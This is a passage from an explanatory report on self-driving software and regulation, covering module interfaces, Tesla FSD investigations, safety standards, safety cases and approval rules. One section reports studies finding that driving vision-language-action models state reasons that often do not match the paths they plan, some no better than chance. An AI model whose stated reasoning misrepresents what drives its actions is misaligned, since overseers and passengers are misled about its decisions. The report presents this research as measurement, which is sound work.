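*L* = *L*(path) + *a* × *L*(objects) + *b* × *L*(predictions)

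where each *L* measures one kind of error and the weights *a* and *b* determine how much the intermediate results matter. With both set to zero, only the path counts.

Joint training can remove the handovers where a fixed rule, such as the minimum score in Autoware's lidar detector, discards information. In a jointly trained network, faint evidence of a cyclist can still influence the path, and if ignoring it leads to bad paths in training, the network learns to use it. But it learns this only from situations in its training data.

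Several handovers remain. The network still needs a route, and perhaps a map. Control software has to turn the network's path into steering and braking, a safety check may reject that path, and a remote assistant or a driver may have to step in.

Many systems sold or published as end-to-end still have internal stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) classifies UniAD, TransFuser and LAV, three well-known research systems, as close to hybrids because they train partly on intermediate tasks such as perception. Interface failures can still occur between such stages. In simulation, for example, DiffusionDrive collided with vehicles it had already detected.

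A network can also learn to make little use of its camera images. A car's current speed and direction are usually a good guide to where it will be in a few seconds, so a network can score well by continuing much as before. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners' paths hardly changed when the images were badly corrupted, but changed greatly when the speed was false. The paper examines whether a hazard is missing from the network's internal data in such cases, or is present without affecting the path. It calls the second case a gap in "perception-action binding". This gap closely resembles an interface failure, although nobody designed an interface at that point in the network.

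Recent closed-loop tests do not settle whether end-to-end or modular systems drive better. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance system openpilot, tested planners from five families in three simulators built from real street scenes. All five families count as end-to-end, and UniAD is the closest to a modular system. The paper used the planners' published weights and converted the simulator images to resemble those from the cameras each planner was trained on, so a low score might reflect the conversion rather than the planner's design.

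The traffic in such tests is often unrealistic too. *DriveE2E* (2025) acknowledges that other vehicles in its closed-loop benchmark repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car sensibly brakes early, a vehicle that would have slowed in real life may hit it from behind. Dauner and colleagues' comparison of rule-based and learned planners doesn't settle the question either, because it did not include perception. A fair test would give a modular and an end-to-end system the same sensors, training data and computing power.

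### What investigators have found at Tesla

Tesla has deployed end-to-end driving on a large scale in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which requires a human driver to watch the road at all times. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end design. NHTSA has two investigations relevant to FSD.

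NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars drove through red lights and others moved into oncoming lanes. At least some of the cars that ran a red light and crashed had apparently stopped completely first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

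A car that stops at a red light and then drives through it may have misread the light, or read it correctly and gone anyway. In a modular system, engineers could normally tell which happened from the log of what perception sent to the planner. Some owners complained that the car's screen showed the wrong signal, which suggests misreading. But in an end-to-end system, the screen doesn't necessarily show the information that determined the path.

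The other investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those the agency reviewed, the software gave no warning until immediately before the crash, if at all. A review of Tesla's responses found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

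In this case the bad handover was between the car and its driver, which joint training does not remove. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long its software takes to recognise poor visibility, to alert the driver and to switch itself off. It also asked for the background to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us".

These findings are limited evidence about end-to-end learning. Poor visibility is a problem for any system that has only cameras. The investigation covers every version of FSD, and the fatal crash happened in November 2023, possibly before the design changed. NHTSA adds that some crashes may have gone unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

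A report that FSD was on does not prove that it caused a crash either. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Katy, Texas, the driver told police that the software had been driving. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). For other crashes, the public can't make this distinction because of redactions in the federal records (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

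### Do the stated reasons match the driving?

Some newer models, called vision-language-action models, generate a written reason before they choose a path, for example that the vehicle will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. If the reasons were reliable, they would restore some of the visibility that joint training takes away.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this in four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They had another language model rewrite the stated decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. Separately, they checked whether a model that announced a move left or right ended up on that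 side. The table covers the three models with enough such announcements.

| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Average shift in path after rewriting the decision | Average shift after blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
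| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing the text had little effect on the path, probably because both followed from the same images and route instructions. Rewriting the text had more effect on Nvidia's two Alpamayo models, but the direction they stated predicted where they went no better than chance.

The coin-toss result may exaggerate the mismatch, because the test looked only at the end of the path. A car that nudges left within a lane that bends to the right can still end up to the right of where it started. That would not explain every mismatch, though. When Manalu and colleagues erased from the images the objects that the models had named, the new reasons no longer mentioned them, but the new path sometimes failed to carry out the new stated manoeuvre.

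*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found an even weaker link between driving models' reasons and the paths they plan. It gave models contradictory reasons for the same scene, including some for emergency braking and others for hard acceleration, but the paths stayed nearly identical as long as the models had images or the car's past motion. The paper concludes that current models produce their reasons alongside the path rather than using them to choose it.

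The training data may contribute to this. Recordings of human driving contain no reasons, so somebody has to add them. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes one method, which extracts the driver's actions from the recorded path, then prompts vision-language models for the most consistent reason. That reason may be plausible but differ from the driver's actual one.

Researchers are trying to make a model's planned path match its stated reasoning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking during the drive whether the two agree. This is difficult because "yield to the cyclist" refers to the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. *Commit2Drive* (2026) treats the stated decision as a commitment that the planner should keep. It notes that most existing methods only measure or encourage agreement, and that guarantees come mainly from rule-based checks outside the model. Even perfect agreement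 would not make a decision safe, because a model can wrongly state that the road is clear and then follow a matching path that hits someone.

### What joint training gains and loses

Advocates of end-to-end learning make a good case that interfaces between modules lose information. Labels, thresholds and scores, such as Waymo's damage score for a utility pole, reduce a scene to a few values, and designers can't foresee every situation in which those values will mislead the planner. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a related reason in a talk quoted by Understanding AI: "codifying human values was really difficult". The British company Wayve, which trains one network for the entire driving task, argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities.

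Critics answer that removing the interface also removes the places where engineers can find and test a fault. Elluswamy concedes part of this, since he said Tesla had used modules because they were "so much easier to debug". Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, made the criticism more strongly when he told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this view because it competes with companies that rely on single networks, but the red-light incidents are hard to interpret, which supports it.

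Waymo's own design combines the two approaches. It has replaced many small modules, which it calls "modular spaghetti", with a few large models. Waymo explained in 2025 that training signals can flow through the whole system via learned embeddings, as in an end-to-end network. But the system also outputs explicit objects and road features, which engineers use for simulation, evaluation and checking paths while the car is driving.

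Giving the planner both an explicit list of objects and embeddings seems the most sensible arrangement at present. The list shows what the system detected, but the path may depend more on the embeddings, so the list can be correct while the path is wrong. Engineers therefore have to test whether changing an object in the list changes the path.

The validation layer may also be less independent than "separate" suggests. Waymo says the model that generates the path also produces objects and signals for validating it. If that model misses an obstacle, the layer may miss it too, unless it also uses its own sensor data. Waymo had described the layer by December 2025, but its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes the following spring.

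The design also creates a new handover. A large vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle, and passes hints to the faster part of the system. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control. If a hint takes two seconds to arrive, a car moving at 15 metres per second has travelled 30 metres in the meantime. Like any other message between modules, the hint therefore needs a timestamp and a rule for when to ignore it.

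## What do safety standards and regulators require of the whole system?

If a slow model sends hints to a fast planner, somebody has to check that the planner ignores hints that are too old. In the United States, the developer can do this check alone, because no federal agency approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. Industry standards describe how to show that such a system is safe, but laws determine whether a company has to show this and to whom.

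### Four standards

| Standard | Subject | How it treats interactions between modules |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | Tests of interfaces as engineers put the parts together, and evidence that a fault in one part does not spread to others |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | Separate evaluation of sensing, planning and actuation, then of the integrated system |
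| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | One argument for the whole product, including its machine learning, its operation and later changes |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Safety of automated driving systems | A common framework for faults and insufficiencies, from design to monitoring on the road |

A company could follow ISO 26262 carefully and still build the software that failed at Tempe. An interface test checks that data arrive in the agreed form and that the receiver handles them as specified. Uber's software could have passed such a test, because it was designed to drop an object's tracking history when the object's label changed. ISO 21448 fits the crash better because it covers dangers that come from the specification itself, but someone still has to anticipate a pedestrian whose label keeps changing.

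UL 4600 lists topics that the developer's safety argument has to address, but sets no maximum crash rate. Koopman, who criticised Cruise and Waymo, was its principal author, so he has a stake in this approach. The NTSB noted in 2019 that the draft standard focused on finished products and would not give comprehensive guidance on road testing such as Uber's in Tempe.

### A safety case for one handover

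A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers start from a broad claim, for example that a robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk in one city, and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each with evidence.

One branch might claim that the car responds safely to a person in the road even if perception keeps changing that person's label. This is an invented sketch of it:

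| Smaller claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The tracker keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes | Recordings replayed with the labels switched at random |
| The prediction module uses those positions for every label, including "unknown" | Predicted paths compared with the paths that objects actually took |
| The planner brakes in time despite the remaining prediction errors | Closed-loop tests with up to two label changes a second |
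| Labels change no more often than that on the road | Fleet logs, with an alert if the limit is exceeded |
| All of this remains true after an update | A rule that reopens the branch when any of the three modules changes |

Tests of single modules can support the claims about the tracker and the prediction module. The fleet logs show whether perception's real behaviour stays within the range the planner can handle, which module tests do not show. In the Tempe crash, the label changed several times in about a second, so a log of that drive would probably have triggered the alert.

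The company writes its own safety case, so it has a reason to look for evidence that supports its claims. A good reviewer tries to refute those claims, for instance by asking what happens if the tracker merges a pedestrian with a parked van. A safety case also doesn't cover a handover that nobody thought to include. For example, Cruise could have written a safety case that dealt very well with pedestrians in front of the car but omitted the case of a pedestrian underneath it.

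### Approval before deployment

In Europe and many other places, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum voted for rules that extend this system to automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum put the same requirements into two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer with approval in one member country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not require members to recognize each other's approvals. Its members are expected to start bringing the rules into national law, but can decline if they explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

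UN Regulation No. 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force, although headlines have reported its adoption. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest possible date is late January 2027.

The draft global regulation requires an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, monitoring in service, and the manufacturer's safety management system (its process for finding and controlling risks). This approach suits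 interface failures because no fixed set of tests could cover every handover between modules in every design. However, the result also depends heavily on how well the authority can judge a safety argument, and under mutual recognition one country's poor judgement affects all the others.

The EU has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Besides the usual tests, the text on EUR-Lex requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. China has published a mandatory national standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

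In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles and makes a named company responsible for how each one drives. It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce risk, without assigning blame. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### Correction afterwards

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, none of which covers automated driving. As the NTSB pointed out, no standard required emergency braking, so Uber's Volvo still met them all after Uber had added its own driving system and switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

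At the time of the Tempe crash, NHTSA invited developers to describe their approach to 12 areas of safety in a voluntary self-assessment. Only 16 had done so by late 2019, although 62 had permits to test in California. The reports varied greatly in detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them. That December, the NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads and evaluate whether the safeguards in them were adequate. It also asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing risk, and to have experts review it before granting a permit.

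NHTSA's 2026 summary of its work, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, includes no compulsory self-assessment. The agency has instead required crash reports since 2021. Before that, it often learned of crashes from the press. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up on these reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Crash reporting is an improvement, but it starts only after a crash, and the NTSB wanted NHTSA to look at the safeguards beforehand.

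NHTSA is also replacing its 2017 guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash. Several of these topics correspond to the failures at Cruise and Waymo. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

Binding rules are further off. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. US law requires such standards to use objective terms and test procedures. A stopping distance is easier to specify and test this way than an argument about how two modules interact, so the standards may consist of whole-vehicle tests. Such tests could catch a car that stops for a school bus but starts moving again too early, if they include that scenario.

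### Two bills that would require a safety case

The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to develop a safety case for each automated driving system and make it available to regulators, as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains. But under the draft bill, manufacturers could certify their own safety cases, and states could not regulate a vehicle whose case was on file with NHTSA, according to an analysis quoted by Smart Cities Dive. A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026.

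The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for autonomous trucks and other commercial vehicles. Manufacturers would have to show, through a safety case, that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Despite the article's title, only a House committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2. In mid-November campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon it (Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

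The details in the safety case would be more useful than the comparison with human drivers, because a system with a good average record can still have a dangerous handover.

### Drones

Aviation regulators assess the whole aircraft. Once the FAA or its European counterpart, EASA, has certified a drone's design, a change to it counts as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. A software update that affects when the propellers stop would almost certainly count as a major change, which needs the regulator's approval.

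But many drones fly without such a certificate. EASA's requirements depend on the operation's risk, and some US delivery drones fly under exemptions with their own conditions. After the crashes in Pendleton, the FAA approved Amazon's changes to how the MK30 senses altitude. Waymo, by contrast, could install a new prediction method across its fleet without asking any federal agency for approval.

### Who checks an update?

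An older UN rule, Regulation No. 156, contains the most direct duty to check how one module's update affects the others. It requires manufacturers to have a process for identifying how an updated system depends on other systems. Such a process might have identified the connection between Waymo's new prediction method and its old rule about obstructing buses. But an auditor could confirm that the process existed without learning whether it had found that connection, and the regulation does not apply in the US.

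The new UN rules leave gaps as well. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching instructions for assessing them. Another British paper considers approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle model, but the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Uber and Volvo had this sort of problem when their systems could send conflicting brake commands. Japan has asked for separate discussion of end-to-end systems, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident involving one.

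Companies and some regulators argue that software changes too quickly for a fixed approval. NHTSA found this to be true of its exemptions, which allow companies to deploy vehicles that do not meet every existing standard, such as ones without a steering wheel. It used to set the conditions once for the vehicle's whole life, but it now issues operating permissions that it can change as the system improves or problems emerge. This is a sensible way to handle updates, but it doesn't cover robotaxis that need no exemption. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, so that the company wouldn't need a new approval each time it changes a model.

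Delaying updates can also endanger people. Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026, which at its reported rate means about 11 injury crashes a month. Suppose each update prevents a tenth of them. Delaying an update by a month would then allow about one injury crash that it would have prevented. Suppose also that a faulty update causes one extra injury crash per 10 million miles and goes unnoticed for three months, causing about five in all. Even a review that caught every such fault would be worth a month's delay only if more than about one update in five was faulty. If each update prevented only 2 percent of injury crashes, the threshold would be about one in 22.

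Critics reply that companies should not be the only judges of their own evidence, and Pennsylvania's experience supports them. After the Tempe crash, the state offered a voluntary review of plans for testing with an operator on board. According to the NTSB, all six companies that applied had to provide more documents or clarification before they received a permit. This shows that their first submissions left questions open, though not that the review prevented a crash. The Center for Auto Safety objects that the SELF DRIVE Act would leave out driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, an omission that Brooks (2026) calls the "Level 2 Loophole".

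The best compromise is probably to require outside review only for updates that change what one module passes on or how another uses it. Deciding which updates qualify would be hard. Waymo, for example, might have classed its new prediction method as an improvement to a single component. A stricter requirement would be to review any update that changes an output on which one of the planner's safety rules depends. Reviewers would need access to the design to apply this requirement, and companies have little reason to grant it unless the law requires them to.

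### What can other companies learn from a recall?

US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA and provide a free remedy. Manufacturers often repair software before filing the recall. Every affected Waymo car had the school bus hotfix 23 days before the company filed. The filing still puts the defect on public record and lets NHTSA examine whether the remedy was adequate, as it is now doing in its recall query on school buses. But NHTSA does not approve the remedy beforehand, and the public report need not include evidence that the new software works safely with the other modules.

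Another developer could write a test from Zoox's report on its driveway collision or Waymo's report on its utility pole collision, because both describe the conditions under which the collision can happen. Waymo's report on gates and chains is far less useful, because another company can't tell from it whether to test its detector or its planner.

A more useful form would have companies report what one module passed on, what the receiving module assumed, which release created the mismatch, and why testing missed it. Zoox and Waymo have already explained some of their failures in useful detail without publishing any code, which weakens any objection from companies that such reports would expose trade secrets.
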